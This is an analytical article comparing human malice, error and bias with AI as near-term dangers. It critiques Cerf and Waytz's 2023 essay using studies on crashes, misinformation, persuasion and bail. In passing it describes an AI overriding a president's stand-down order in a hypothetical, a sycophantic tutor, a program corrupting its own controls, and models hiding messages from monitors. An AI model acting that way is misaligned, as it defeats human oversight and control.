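# Human malice and bias compared with artificial intelligence as near-term dangers

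## What is being compared, and the terms of the comparison

Some writers hold that human malice and bad judgement are a greater danger to humanity in the coming years than artificial intelligence (AI) is, a claim Cerf and Waytz (2023) make in the title of *If you worry about humanity, you should be more scared of humans*. They argue that people have fought wars, run frauds and spread lies throughout recorded history, while AI systems have had little time to do large-scale harm. Frank Islam (2023), in *What form of artificial intelligence is more dangerous to our future*, ranked humans above bots as a danger because people write the programs and decide where to use them. Another argument is that engineers can examine and change an AI system, but nobody can do this with a president or a terrorist.

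### Warnings and replies, 2014 to 2023

The claim arose in response to a series of warnings about AI. In 2014 Elon Musk recommended *Superintelligence*, a book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom about machines that greatly exceed human minds in nearly every field, and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". Stephen Hawking told the BBC that year that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". Bill Gates said he was worried too, and Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* opens with all three remarks. BioEdge's *Brace yourself, humanity!* (2015) reports that Hawking told a London conference that year that computers would overtake humans within a hundred years, and that people had to make sure the machines' goals matched their own.

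Edward Moore Geist (2015), a historian by training with a fellowship in nuclear security, replied that summer in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Is artificial intelligence really an existential threat to humanity?*, which Transcend Media Service (2015) reprinted in full, makes two independent arguments.

One argument draws on the history of AI research. In the late 1950s Herbert Simon and Allen Newell built the General Problem Solver, a program that could in principle solve any fully specified puzzle. It did badly on practical problems, because most of those are not fully specified. Researchers then found that knowledge mattered more than clever inference, and by the end of the 1980s they had proved that querying even a simple store of knowledge could take exponentially long in the worst case. From this he concluded that no machine would gain godlike power overnight by thinking alone.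 The other argument concerns the AI already on its way in 2015. He argued that it could threaten human survival without being cleverer than people, simply by making the technologies behind the twentieth century's threats "faster, cheaper, and more deadly". The danger lay in its "potential for amplifying human stupidity". He pointed to a Pentagon project for submarine-hunting drones, which could upset long-standing strategic assumptions.

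The historical argument is much weaker now than it was in 2015, when he could still write that researchers had struggled to build machines that showed much evidence of intelligence at all. A proof about the worst case also does not limit what a system can do in ordinary cases. The argument about stupidity does not depend on the history, so it is unaffected.

After the program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol, a viewpoint in Communications of the ACM argued that the danger lay in human credulity. People see a machine win at Go and assume it is clever in other ways, so they trust it with tasks it can't do, such as identifying a disease it wasn't designed to diagnose. The viewpoint assumed that every AI system is narrow. Large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text to predict and produce text, have weakened that assumption because one model can handle many unrelated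 tasks. Scientists were still worried about misplaced trust in 2023, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Test for humans* reported.

Two open statements appeared that year. The Future of Life Institute, which Musk had helped to fund, called for a pause on "giant AI experiments" and asked whether people should let machines flood their information channels with "propaganda and untruth". In May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement signed by over 350 people, including Sam Altman of OpenAI. The statement, as quoted by Gizmodo, called for treating "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It doesn't specify who or what would cause the extinction, so it covers both a person using AI to kill on that scale and a machine doing so without human instruction.

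### Three claims in the same words

"Humans are more dangerous than AI" can mean at least three things, and evidence for one of them often does nothing for the others.

The comparison can be between people acting without AI and AI systems acting on their own. Wars, murders and negligence are examples of the first. An example of the second is an AI agent (a system that uses tools to take actions over many steps, whereas a chatbot only answers) breaking into a computer that nobody told it to access. The historical record shows far more harm by people, if only because people have been around much longer than AI agents.

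The comparison can also be between people who use AI to do harm and AI systems that do harm nobody intended. Both sides now involve AI, so the death toll of past wars doesn't help decide which is the greater danger. That depends on how often people intend the harm and how often it results from a fault in the system. Deliberate misuse calls for checks on users and criminal law, while system faults call for better training and testing.

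The comparison can also be a claim about which danger deserves attention first, which depends on both the size of each danger and how much an additional year of work would reduce it. Someone may grant that people have done nearly all the harm so far and still want the next researcher to work on AI, because that danger is growing or because its worst case is worse. Someone else may think AI is the larger danger but doubt that more research would reduce it.

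### Malice, error, bias, misuse and misalignment

Malice is the intention to harm others, as when a dismissed employee uses an old password to wreck the company's files. An error is an unintended mistake, such as opening an attachment in a fake email, which may do as much damage. A cognitive bias is a tendency to make errors of judgement in the same direction. A householder who always expects builders to finish sooner than they do is overconfident rather than just unlucky. Biases add up over many decisions instead of partly cancelling out as random errors do.

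Misuse is harm that a person intentionally causes with AI, as when a swindler clones a daughter's voice and phones her mother for money. Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system pursues and what its developers or users intend. For example, a homework chatbot might learn, from training that rewarded agreeable answers, to call a weak essay excellent, even though its developers wanted a tutor and the pupil wanted a better mark.

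Misalignment needs no ill will, so talk of "evil" machines is mistaken. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a critic of the sceptic Michael Shermer rejected the idea that a machine must have consciousness or emotions to be a threat. Nor must a machine be very clever. Geist, who thought superintelligence impossible in practice, described EURISKO, a program by Douglas Lenat that rewrote its own rules and won a national wargame tournament in 1981 and 1982. It needed supervision to stop it from corrupting its own control structure, and Lenat eventually had to restrict its ability to modify itself.

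In the argument that AI is easier to correct than people, "transparency" means three separate things. The first is access to a system's internals. A developer can read every number inside a model, though companies often keep those numbers from outsiders. The second is understanding those internals, whose mathematical structures are hard to interpret even for experts with full access. The third is truthful self-report, meaning that the reasons a system gives for an answer match what produced it. Developers can have complete access to a model, understand it only partly, and still get unreliable accounts of its reasons from it. People's internals are almost inaccessible, and self-deception can distort the accounts they give of their own motives. AI is therefore plainly more transparent than people in the sense of access, for those who hold the model, but whether it is more transparent in the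 other two senses has to be tested by experiment.

### What "near-term" has meant

Researchers have often used "near-term" to describe features of a problem other than its timing. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, collected definitions from research on the ethics of AI. Brundage defined near-term issues by time, as those that society is "grappling with today", and long-term issues by technology, as those that arise or grow much worse once AI is far more advanced. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh also considered certainty, describing immediate challenges as having fairly clear players and parameters, which longer-term ones lack. Prunkl and Whittlestone found that the term combines four scales: how advanced the AI is, how far off its effects are, how certain they are and how extreme they are. A problem can be near-term on one scale and long-term on another. Algorithms already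 in use, for example, involve near-term capabilities but may entrench inequalities that last for generations.

This confusion has led to arguments in which one side rebuts a claim the other did not make. Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Dafoe and Russell pointed out that Bostrom's argument did not assume it would come soon.

In a comparison with people, it is more useful to define "near-term" by the calendar, as harm over the next few years from whatever systems exist then. If it means harm from today's systems, its content changes with every release, and a 2023 judgment that people are the nearer danger covers only the systems of 2023. AI agents are changing that content fast. In 2020 the standard near-term examples were data privacy, algorithmic bias, accidents with self-driving cars and autonomous weapons. By March 2026, *The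 AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of published AI risks, had a separate category for AI systems that interact with one another, and it cited experimental results there. Driving models trained on American and on Indian customs for yielding to emergency vehicles blocked traffic in 77.5% of scenarios, though both had the goal of clearing a path. Advanced language models could pass each other messages hidden in ordinary text, and oversight systems of equal ability missed them. Only 7% of the frameworks in the catalogue cover risks of this kind, so published lists are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

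### Rates and counterfactuals

Totals mislead when one side has had far more chances to do harm. Suppose, with invented figures, that human drivers in a city cause 200 crashes a year and driverless taxis cause 6. If the humans drive 100 million miles and the taxis 1 million, the humans crash twice per million miles and the taxis six times, so the taxis' crash rate is three times as high despite their lower total. Cerf and Waytz cite the American total for crashes without a mileage figure for human drivers or driverless cars. The unit has to suit the harm, such as miles for driving, decisions for bail or hiring, and years for war. A human baseline means people doing the same task under the same conditions, since a taxi that keeps to dry city streets has an easier job than a lorry driver in January.

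A rate is still not enough. The other half of a fair comparison is the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened otherwise:

AI's contribution = harm with AI − harm in the same situation without it.

AI's net harm can be negative if it prevents more harm than it causes. Suppose a hiring program wrongs applicants half as often per decision as a human recruiter, but a firm uses it on ten times as many people. The program then wrongs five times as many people as the recruiter did. Whether it increases harm overall depends on what would have happened to the extra applicants without it. The program halves the harm if human recruiters would have judged all of them, but adds to it if nobody would have.

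Harm from misuse must also be measured against what would have happened without AI. A swindler who uses a cloned voice might otherwise have telephoned in his own, in which case AI accounts only for the additional money he obtains. Attributing the whole loss to AI overstates its part, but attributing it all to the swindler because he intended it ignores the victims he could not have fooled before. Catastrophes that have never occurred have no observed rate, so people who compare them rely on forecasts.

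### How published risks divide by cause

Slattery and colleagues offer the nearest thing to a count of what experts blame on people and what they blame on machines. They extracted 1,725 risks from 74 published frameworks and found enough detail in 1,480 of them to code each by cause, intent and timing. The cause is a human decision, an AI system's decision, or something else, which includes interaction between the two. Intent records whether the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing records whether it arises before or after deployment. Two kinds of risk come out almost as opposites on cause:

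| Coding | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | All coded risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human cause | 76% | 8% | 38% |
| AI cause | 14% | 74% | 42% |
| Other or unclear cause | 10% | 18% | 20% |
| Intentional | 85% | 52% | 35% |
| Unintentional | 3% | 14% | 35% |
| Other or unclear intent | 13% | 34% | 30% |
| Before deployment | 3% | 18% | 13% |
| After deployment | 89% | 33% | 62% |
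| Both or unclear timing | 9% | 48% | 25% |

The left-hand column is mostly misuse and the middle one is misalignment. Their timing differs because a criminal needs a finished tool, whereas an unwanted goal can form in training and become apparent only in use. The most common combination in the whole catalogue, at 18%, is a human acting intentionally after deployment, followed by an AI system doing unintended harm after deployment, at 14%. Published concern is therefore divided fairly evenly between people misusing AI and AI doing what nobody intended.

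"Intentional" is much broader than malice in this scheme. Coders apply it to an AI system whenever harm is an expected result of the system's goal, which is why 52% of the misalignment risks are labelled intentional. The percentages count descriptions of risks in documents. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is. A single reviewer coded each one, and nobody outside the team has yet tested whether other coders would agree. The 42% for AI and 38% for humans therefore measure how often risk frameworks describe each as the cause, regardless of how much damage each does.

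The split also depends partly on convention. Autonomous weapons can fail in ways that no commander wanted, but the catalogue mostly lists them under the deliberate decisions of the people who control them. Among descriptions of the risk that users rely too heavily on an AI system, the coders found a human cause in 45%, an AI cause in 23%, and either a mixture of the two or no clear cause in 32%.

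## The 2023 article that told readers to fear humans more than AI

Moran Cerf and Adam Waytz published their four-page article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in September 2023, a few months after the two open statements about AI. Cerf is a neuroscientist and professor of business at Columbia University who used to work in cybersecurity, and Waytz is a professor of management at Northwestern University. They call the fears about misinformation, unemployment and machines that outpace human intelligence "well founded" and accept that AI can become an imminent threat, but they object that the warnings leave out the danger from people.

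### The argument

The argument has four premises.

1. People already cause the harms that the open statements expect from AI. They spread false news, leak secrets and judge each other unfairly, and in war games senior leaders have leaned towards catastrophic attacks.
2. Warnings about AI draw attention away from those people, because the public can attend to only so many threats at once.
3. The right test for an AI system is whether it does better than people at the same task. Critics usually ask whether it is perfect.
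4. AI is currently the best tool for improving human decisions about large-scale threats such as war, pandemics and climate change.

The 2023 article concludes that human decision-making is currently "a far bigger threat to humanity" than AI, and that the best protection is for people to make such decisions with AI's help.

The title tells readers to be more scared of people than of AI, but the closing paragraph asks only that they "equally pay attention" to people. Equal attention is much easier to defend, since it requires only that human misconduct be a serious danger that the public neglects. Supporting the title's stronger claim would require measuring both dangers on the same scale, which the article doesn't do.

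The first premise is also in tension with the last. AI had a short record of large-scale harm in 2023 partly because people had not yet given it much to decide. Cerf and Waytz's remedy would give it a part in decisions about nuclear war, which would remove one of the reasons the record was short. AI's record on minor decisions is weak evidence of how it would handle major ones.

The article also argues that "humans are often the ones pressing the buttons". Companies choose whether to replace their staff with chatbots, and people run and use the social networks that critics blame for political polarisation. This is a sensible point about responsibility but a poor way to measure danger. If every harm that involves an AI system counts against the person who built or bought it, people are the greater danger by definition, regardless of the evidence.

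Both men had professional ties to AI. Waytz had consulted with Google on its chatbot, Bard. Cerf held a fellowship from the Carnegie Corporation, which funded his work, and he studied uses of neuroscience and AI in nuclear decisions. The article mentions his research on a "digital twin", a program that imitates how a particular leader thinks under calmer conditions and advises that leader in a crisis. Waytz and Cerf disclosed these ties in the article and its contributor notes, but the formal disclosure statement reports no potential conflict of interest. The ties matter most for the premise that AI is the best available tool. To support it, they report that their own exploration found AI superior to people in nearly all critical decisions, but they cite no publication, so readers can't check how many decisions they examined or who judged the right answer.

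The rest of their evidence varies in quality. Their examples of bail and health-care algorithms come from published research. But for the claim that AI has corrected wrongful convictions, they cite a Vice story that, judging by the link, is about a Detroit police chief and facial recognition software that misidentifies people 96% of the time.

### False news before and after chatbots

On misinformation, Cerf and Waytz rely on *The spread of true and false news online* (Science, 2018), by Vosoughi, Roy and Aral of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The three researchers traced how claims examined by six fact-checking organisations spread on Twitter from 2006 to 2017. The "126,000 stories" that Cerf and Waytz mention are cascades, meaning unbroken chains of retweets that begin with a single tweet, and about 3 million people took part in them. If ten people independently post the same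 rumour and nobody retweets it, that counts as ten cascades.

Users were 70% more likely to retweet a false claim than a true one, even after the researchers allowed for the posting account's age, activity and following. True claims took about six times as long as false ones to reach 1,500 people. Vosoughi and colleagues suspected that novelty was part of the reason, because false rumours differed more from what users had seen in the previous 60 days and drew more surprise in the replies. They also worried that fact-checkers might choose unusual rumours, so they had three students check a further 13,240 cascades that no fact-checking organisation had verified, and found nearly the same pattern. Twitter funded the research, and Roy had been the company's chief media scientist from 2013 to 2017, according to MIT News.

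The finding that Cerf and Waytz quote concerns bots, the automated accounts that post and repost. Vosoughi and colleagues used a detection program to identify bots, then ran their analysis with and without them. Bots sped up true and false news about equally, so people had to be the reason false news spread more than true news.

Cerf and Waytz turn this into a larger claim, that people are "far more responsible for spreading misinformation than technology", but that doesn't follow. Suppose, with invented figures, that a true story would reach 600 people without bots and a false one 1,000, and that bots double both. The stories now reach 1,200 and 2,000 people. Bots haven't changed the false story's proportional lead, yet half the people who saw it did so because of bots. Vosoughi and colleagues explained why false stories spread further than true ones, but that doesn't establish how much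 false news Twitter would have carried without bots.

The results also don't show whether the people who spread the rumours acted out of malice. Vosoughi and colleagues explicitly made no claim about those people's intentions, and someone who passes on a surprising falsehood may well believe it.

The data also end in 2017, when a Twitter bot could repeat a message but not argue with a doubtful reader. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested how well newer systems persuade people in conversation. The preprint, mainly from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the University of Oxford, reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations. In the first three, British participants rated their agreement with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100. The platform then randomly assigned each participant to a typed conversation with a human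 persuader or an AI model, or to a control chat with an AI about a neutral topic. Nobody told the participants which kind of partner they had. Persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, after which participants rated the policy again.

The people on the other side had good reason to try hard, since the best could win £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the policies and had about eight hours of paid preparation.

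| Human persuaders | Change in agreement, compared with the control chat | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |

Forty-three of the debaters then came back for coaching. They practised against the AI that had beaten them and read what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved slightly, though by too little to rule out chance, and the AI still led them by 4.1 points. Its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero when the researchers slowed it down, limiting its messages to roughly the length of a debater's and making it take about a minute and a half to send each one, as long as a debater took to type.

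AI's advantage therefore seems to come from volume. At full speed, it wrote 294 words per reply, compared with 54 for a debater, and made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed. Across people and AI, the number of claims closely predicted persuasion, and did so better than the number of accurate claims. Participants were also poor at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that a partner had lied was almost unrelated to the share of that partner's claims that were inaccurate.

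In the fourth experiment, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. AI increased donations by 21.3 pence per person compared with the control chat, while canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years increased them by 6.6 pence.

These effects mostly faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the policy conversations, AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Neither AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on new donations. The participants were also paid volunteers who typed to strangers. Most people will not spend 14 minutes with a political chatbot without being paid, and the number of people a campaign reaches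 can matter more than how persuasive it is.

The experiments still undermine Cerf and Waytz's use of the Twitter research. The researchers told each AI what to argue, so the results are evidence about misuse, not about machines that pursue their own aims, and a defender of the article could say that people are still directing the AI. But a propagandist with one of these systems can change more minds per conversation than one who hires professionals, and doesn't have to find or pay anyone. AI adds that advantage to the harm people can already do. Its persuasiveness could also be a benefit where it replaces even less accurate advocacy, and nobody has yet measured how often each of these happens. The article was a fair account of false news on Twitter up to 2017, but it is a poor guide to political argument in 2026.

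### Where the 95% and the 98% come from

Cerf and Waytz write that human errors caused 95% of security breaches, according to "a recent study" by IBM. Their source, the cybersecurity news site The Hacker News (2021), described a study of thousands of IBM's customers in over 130 countries. The study is almost certainly IBM's 2014 Cyber Security Intelligence Index. SC World's *"Human error" contributes to nearly all cyber incidents* reported that the index covered close to 1,000 clients and incidents from 2013, ten years before Cerf and Waytz wrote.

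The wording also changed as the claim was repeated. IBM had called human error "a contributing factor" in those incidents, according to Duo Security's *Human Error Accounts for Over 95 Percent of Security Incidents, Reports IBM*. Howarth (2014) explained on IBM's blog that many of the incidents were successful attacks by outsiders who exploited the weaknesses of staff. If a clerk clicks on a link sent by a criminal, for example, the incident counts towards the 95% even though the criminal meant harm. The figure can't show that error matters more than malice, since the same incident may involve both. It also comes from companies whose staff were all human, so human error would turn up in most incidents however careful the staff were.

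Cerf and Waytz write that human error accounts for 98% of the more than six million road crashes in the United States each year. They cite a press release from the federal road-safety agency and a poster on distracted driving from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs a fleet of government vehicles. A companion GSA poster attributes 80% of crashes to driver inattention, and GSA (2016) attributed 90% to human error in general. *Human error as a cause of vehicle crashes* (Smith, 2013) lists the main studies behind such figures. An American study from 1979 put the share at 90–93%, a British one from 1980 at 95% with pedestrians' mistakes included, and an American one from 2001 at 99%. The origin of the 98% figure is unclear, but the figure is within the usual range.

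The most widely quoted figure, 94%, comes from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Critical Reasons for Crashes Investigated in the National Motor Vehicle Crash Causation* (2018), which summarised a survey of 5,470 crashes between 2005 and 2007. Investigators went to the scene and normally recorded one "critical reason" for each crash, which was often the last failure in the chain of events. They assigned it to the driver in 94% of crashes, to the vehicle in 2% and to the surroundings in 2%, and the reason was unknown in the rest. If a driver with worn tyres takes a badly designed bend too fast in the rain, an investigator who may record only one reason will probably record the speed. Investigators also examined the vehicles only from the outside, so they could easily miss a mechanical fault.

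NHTSA warned readers that a "critical reason" is neither the cause of a crash nor a finding of fault, and several of its officials told Smith that they deliberately avoided mentioning causation. People who quote the 94% figure usually leave out this warning. In January 2022, Jennifer Homendy, chair of the National Transportation Safety Board, called the figure misleading and said the Department of Transportation should stop using it, as Automotive Fleet's *Nation's Top Safety Investigator Calls Out DOT for Misleading Crash Stat* (2022) reported.

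Even a perfectly accurate share would not answer the question. Suppose that drivers really do cause 94 of every 100 crashes, and that machines replace all of them. The 94 crashes disappear and the machines cause some number of their own, *m*, so that

new total = 6 + *m*.

The change makes the roads safer if *m* is below 94 and more dangerous if it is above. The 94% is the most that a perfect machine could save, but *m* can't be worked out from it. Smith made the related point that automation moves some of the error from the driver to the designer.

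Cerf and Waytz estimate that driverless cars will reduce "this proportion", the share of crashes caused by driver error, by 76%. They link the estimate to a consultancy's report on the European market for car parts and repairs in 2030. A fall in that share would in any case prove little about safety, because on a road with no human drivers, driver error would cause 0% of crashes even if there were twice as many crashes as before.

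### Driverless cars and human drivers over the same distance

A proper comparison needs the rate *m* describes, measured over the same distance as the human rate. Kusano and colleagues published such a comparison in a peer-reviewed study in 2024. They compared the crashes that Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, had to report to federal regulators over 7.1 million miles with human benchmarks from earlier research. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), where ADS stands for automated driving systems, gives Waymo's rate as 80% lower for crashes with any reported injury and 55% lower for crashes reported to the police.

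If human drivers have *h* injury crashes per million miles, then

Waymo's rate = (1 − 0.80) × *h* = 0.2*h*.

The human rate is five times as high for any value of *h*. If people had 3 injury crashes per million miles, they would have about 21 over 7.1 million miles, and Waymo's taxis would have about 4.

Insurance claims provide a separate check because they do not depend on what a company reports to a regulator. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. The researchers in that study also compared the taxis with drivers of the newest cars, which have aids such as automatic braking. The table sets each human benchmark at 100.

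| Measure | Waymo miles | Human benchmark | Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes with any reported injury | 7.1 million | 100 | 20 |
| Crashes reported to the police | 7.1 million | 100 | 45 |
| Injury claims, against all drivers | 25.3 million | 100 | 8 |
| Injury claims, against drivers of the newest cars | 25.3 million | 100 | 10 |
| Property damage claims, against all drivers | 25.3 million | 100 | 12 |
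| Property damage claims, against drivers of the newest cars | 25.3 million | 100 | 14 |

By 2025 Kusano and colleagues had extended their comparison to 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into eleven types. Collisions between vehicles at junctions fell the most, and single-vehicle crashes also fell significantly.

These numbers describe one company's taxis in places that it chose. Engineers call the conditions in which a driving system is meant to work, such as streets, speeds and weather, its "operational design domain". None of the four cities has snowy winters, and a taxi that never leaves its mapped district avoids many of the roads on which people crash. Kusano and colleagues partly adjusted for such differences by correcting for road type, vehicle type and unreported minor crashes, and the insurance benchmark matched drivers by zip code. But the adjusted figures can't be used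 to predict how the same taxis would do on icy country roads.

The human benchmark is also an average that includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Sober, alert drivers crash less often, but the table doesn't list them separately. Several million miles are also far too few to compare death rates, because only about one American crash in 140 is fatal, according to Cerf and Waytz's own totals.

*Where ADS Crashes Differ* compares shares rather than rates. It looks at what proportion of driverless cars' crashes and of human drivers' crashes fall into each type. This requires no mileage data, so it can cover every company that reports crashes, but it doesn't show which kind of driver crashes more often. The human-error percentages have the same limitation.

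Despite its limits, the Waymo comparison supports the article better than anything the article itself says about driving. It backs the premise that critics should compare machines with people, not with perfection, at least for one job that people already do and that leaves a record of millions of miles. Extending the result to AI in general is much harder. A political chatbot may add new conversations instead of replacing a human canvasser's, and then the right baseline is no conversation. A system that advises on nuclear war will never build up the kind of record that made the taxi comparison possible.

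### Other versions of the claim

Others made the claim before and after 2023, with different human failings in mind. In *Fear Humans, Not Artificial Intelligence*, Love (2016) argued that AI was more likely to go wrong through incompetence than through malice. He imagined an AI in charge of the American nuclear arsenal during the Cold War. A reactor melts down, the power grid fails, and the AI infers that a Soviet attack has begun. The president orders it to stand down, but his voice shakes, so the AI concludes that someone is forcing him and fires the missiles.

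Love counted this as human incompetence, because the machine only followed its programming. Yet a machine that overrides its commander because of a mistaken inference is very close to what people mean when they worry about misalignment, so much of his disagreement with them is about what to call the failure. He also expected the real dangers of AI to be economic, above all the permanent loss of whole classes of jobs, a prediction that does not depend on what the failure is called. His view that AI had made no qualitative advance since the 1980s has held up poorly.

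John Loeffler argued that bias is the thing to fear. The Lifeboat Foundation's *The Biggest Danger of AI Isn't Skynet*, a repost of the start of his article, contrasts the human capacity for harm with the murderous machines of the *Terminator* films. His argument depends less on history than Cerf and Waytz's, since a biased person can put bias into a program that then makes decisions about thousands of others. The writer Joseph Jones, quoted in WVU E-News' *AI doesn't threaten humanity, its owners do* (2024), complained more broadly that human character has not kept up with human technology. The notice's headline blames a much smaller group, the people who own the systems.

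In Arab News' *The real danger isn't AI, it's human stupidity*, the columnist Rafael Hernandez de Santiago blamed a failure to recognise the limits of technology, institutions or oneself. He cited the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer's view that stupidity is more dangerous than malice, because one can confront a malicious person, while a stupid one is sure of being right. He also granted that AI can add to the harm by magnifying human flaws, and that it can write more deceptive phishing emails than people do. His point about magnifying flaws is similar to Geist's 2015 warning about amplifying human stupidity.

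The practical advice also differs. Hernandez de Santiago wanted enforceable rules for companies, better public understanding of AI and more humility about what it can do. Love wanted society to look after people who lose their jobs to AI. Of this group, only Cerf and Waytz went from distrusting human judgement to proposing that AI take a larger part in life-and-death decisions.

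## Bias in bail decisions, health care and language models

Cerf and Waytz drew on Sendhil Mullainathan, an economist at the University of Chicago, for the idea that software bias is easy to remove. In *Biased Algorithms Are Easier to Fix Than Biased People* (2019), Mullainathan compared two studies of racial discrimination he had co-written. In one, published in 2004, he and Marianne Bertrand answered real job advertisements with invented résumés and randomly gave half of them distinctively Black names. The résumés with white names got 50% more callbacks. In the other, he and three colleagues examined software that American health systems used to choose patients for extra care, and found that it underestimated how ill Black patients were.

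The hiring study took months of covert work. The researchers collected advertisements every day, faxed résumés and set up voicemail boxes for the replies. Their result was an average across employers, which didn't prove that any particular firm had discriminated. Testing the health software only required running patients' records through it and comparing the scores. The software's bias was also easier to correct. Mullainathan wrote that training people out of implicit bias has a modest effect at best, whereas he and his colleagues had already built a prototype that corrected the software.

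He was therefore claiming that bias in software is easier to detect and easier to correct. Neither claim implies that biased software does less harm while it is in use. Even an easily corrected bias can do great harm if nobody looks for it for years. Software can also affect many more people than a prejudiced manager, whose decisions affect those who apply to one firm. The health software affected roughly 100 million people.

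### Bail decisions in New York

Bail decisions are useful for comparing people with an algorithm because the law gives the judge a narrow task. Soon after an arrest, an American judge decides whether the defendant will wait for trial at home or in jail. The judge is supposed to base this decision only on a prediction of what the defendant would do if released. In most states, judges consider whether the defendant would commit a new crime or fail to return to court, but New York judges are supposed to consider only failure to return.

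*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017) uses records of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. The researchers set some aside for a final check and worked with 554,689. Judges had released 73.6% of these defendants, and 15.2% of those released went on to miss a court date. The researchers trained an algorithm on 80% of the cases and tested it on the rest. The algorithm was a series of many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. It used the defendant's current charge, criminal record and age, but not race, to predict the probability of a missed court date. The paper calls this outcome "crime" for convenience, so its headline crime figures for New York refer only to missed court dates.

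The judges' decisions differed most from the algorithm's predictions among the riskiest defendants. Judges released 48.5% of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated most likely to miss court, and 56.3% of those released failed to appear.

This doesn't yet prove that an algorithm would choose better, because nobody knows what the jailed defendants would have done if released. A judge may have seen something in the courtroom that isn't in the records. Suppose judges jail every young defendant with a gang tattoo, and the tattoo does predict trouble. The algorithm has no data on tattoos and learns only from the young defendants whom judges released, none of whom has one. It would therefore wrongly rate the tattooed defendants as safe.

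Kleinberg and colleagues dealt with this in two ways. The first uses the fact that some judges are stricter than others. Which judge hears a case depends mostly on who is working that day, so lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. The researchers took the people released by the most lenient fifth of judges and simulated jailing more of them, starting with those the algorithm rated riskiest. They knew how all these people had behaved, so they did not have to guess outcomes. They then compared the results with those of stricter judges. The next most lenient fifth jailed an extra 6.6% of defendants and had 9.9% fewer missed court dates. The algorithm could have achieved the same reduction by jailing an extra 2.8%, or a reduction of 20.1% by jailing as many as the judges did.

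The second method simulates a full replacement, in which the algorithm ranks everyone and also releases some people whom judges had jailed. The researchers had to guess how those people would have behaved, based on the outcomes of similar defendants whom judges had released. Out of every 1,000 defendants, the judges jailed 264, and 113 of the others missed a court date. If the algorithm also jailed 264, about 85 would miss one. To keep the number who missed a date at 113, it would need to jail only about 153. In the journal version, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) reported these gains as 24.7% fewer missed dates or 41.9% fewer people in jail.

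The researchers also tested how much the result depended on the guesses. In the worst case, they assumed that everyone whom even the most lenient judges would have jailed would certainly miss court. The working paper reports remaining gains of 14.4% and 18.5%, but the rates printed beside those percentages imply gains of only about 7.5% and 11%. The algorithm still does better than the judges on either set of figures. The gains were smaller than New York's in a second dataset, which covered 151,461 people charged with felonies in 40 large urban counties. In that dataset, where re-arrest also counted as a failure, the algorithm could have cut failures by 18.8% or jailing by 24.5%.

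The algorithm's effect on racial disparities depends on a choice people make after it has produced its predictions. The table shows the results of using it to jail as many people as the judges did.

| Who chooses whom to jail | Fall in missed court dates | Black share of those jailed | Black or Hispanic share of those jailed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | – | 57.3% | 88.9% |
| Algorithm, ranking by risk alone | 24.7% | 59.8% | 90.1% |
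| Algorithm, held to the judges' racial mix | 24.6% | 57.3% | 88.9% |
| Algorithm, held to the racial mix of all defendants | 23.0% | 48.8% | 82.0% |

When the algorithm ranks defendants by risk alone, the jail population is slightly less white than under the judges. The racial gap narrows only with an added rule that limits how many Black and Hispanic defendants the algorithm may jail, and that rule has to use the defendants' race. Cerf and Waytz cite this study for "less racially biased outcomes" but leave out the rule. Matching the jail's racial mix to that of all defendants reduces the improvement by less than two percentage points, and nobody could expect a courthouse full of judges to follow the same instruction so exactly.

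### Why the judges did worse

Kleinberg and colleagues also trained a second algorithm to predict what judges would decide, using no data on how any defendant had behaved. To match the 9.9% reduction above, this algorithm needed to jail an extra 4.7% of defendants, compared with 6.6% for the real judges. Whatever made judges depart from their usual pattern, such as a mood or a defendant's manner, made their decisions worse on average.

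Defendants' faces may influence whom judges jail. In *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) gave an algorithm only the pixels of defendants' mug shots, and it accounted for up to half of the predictable variation in whom judges jailed. Judges may also differ considerably from one another. In a later study of New York City, reported by Courthouse News, Ashesh Rambachan estimated that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct.

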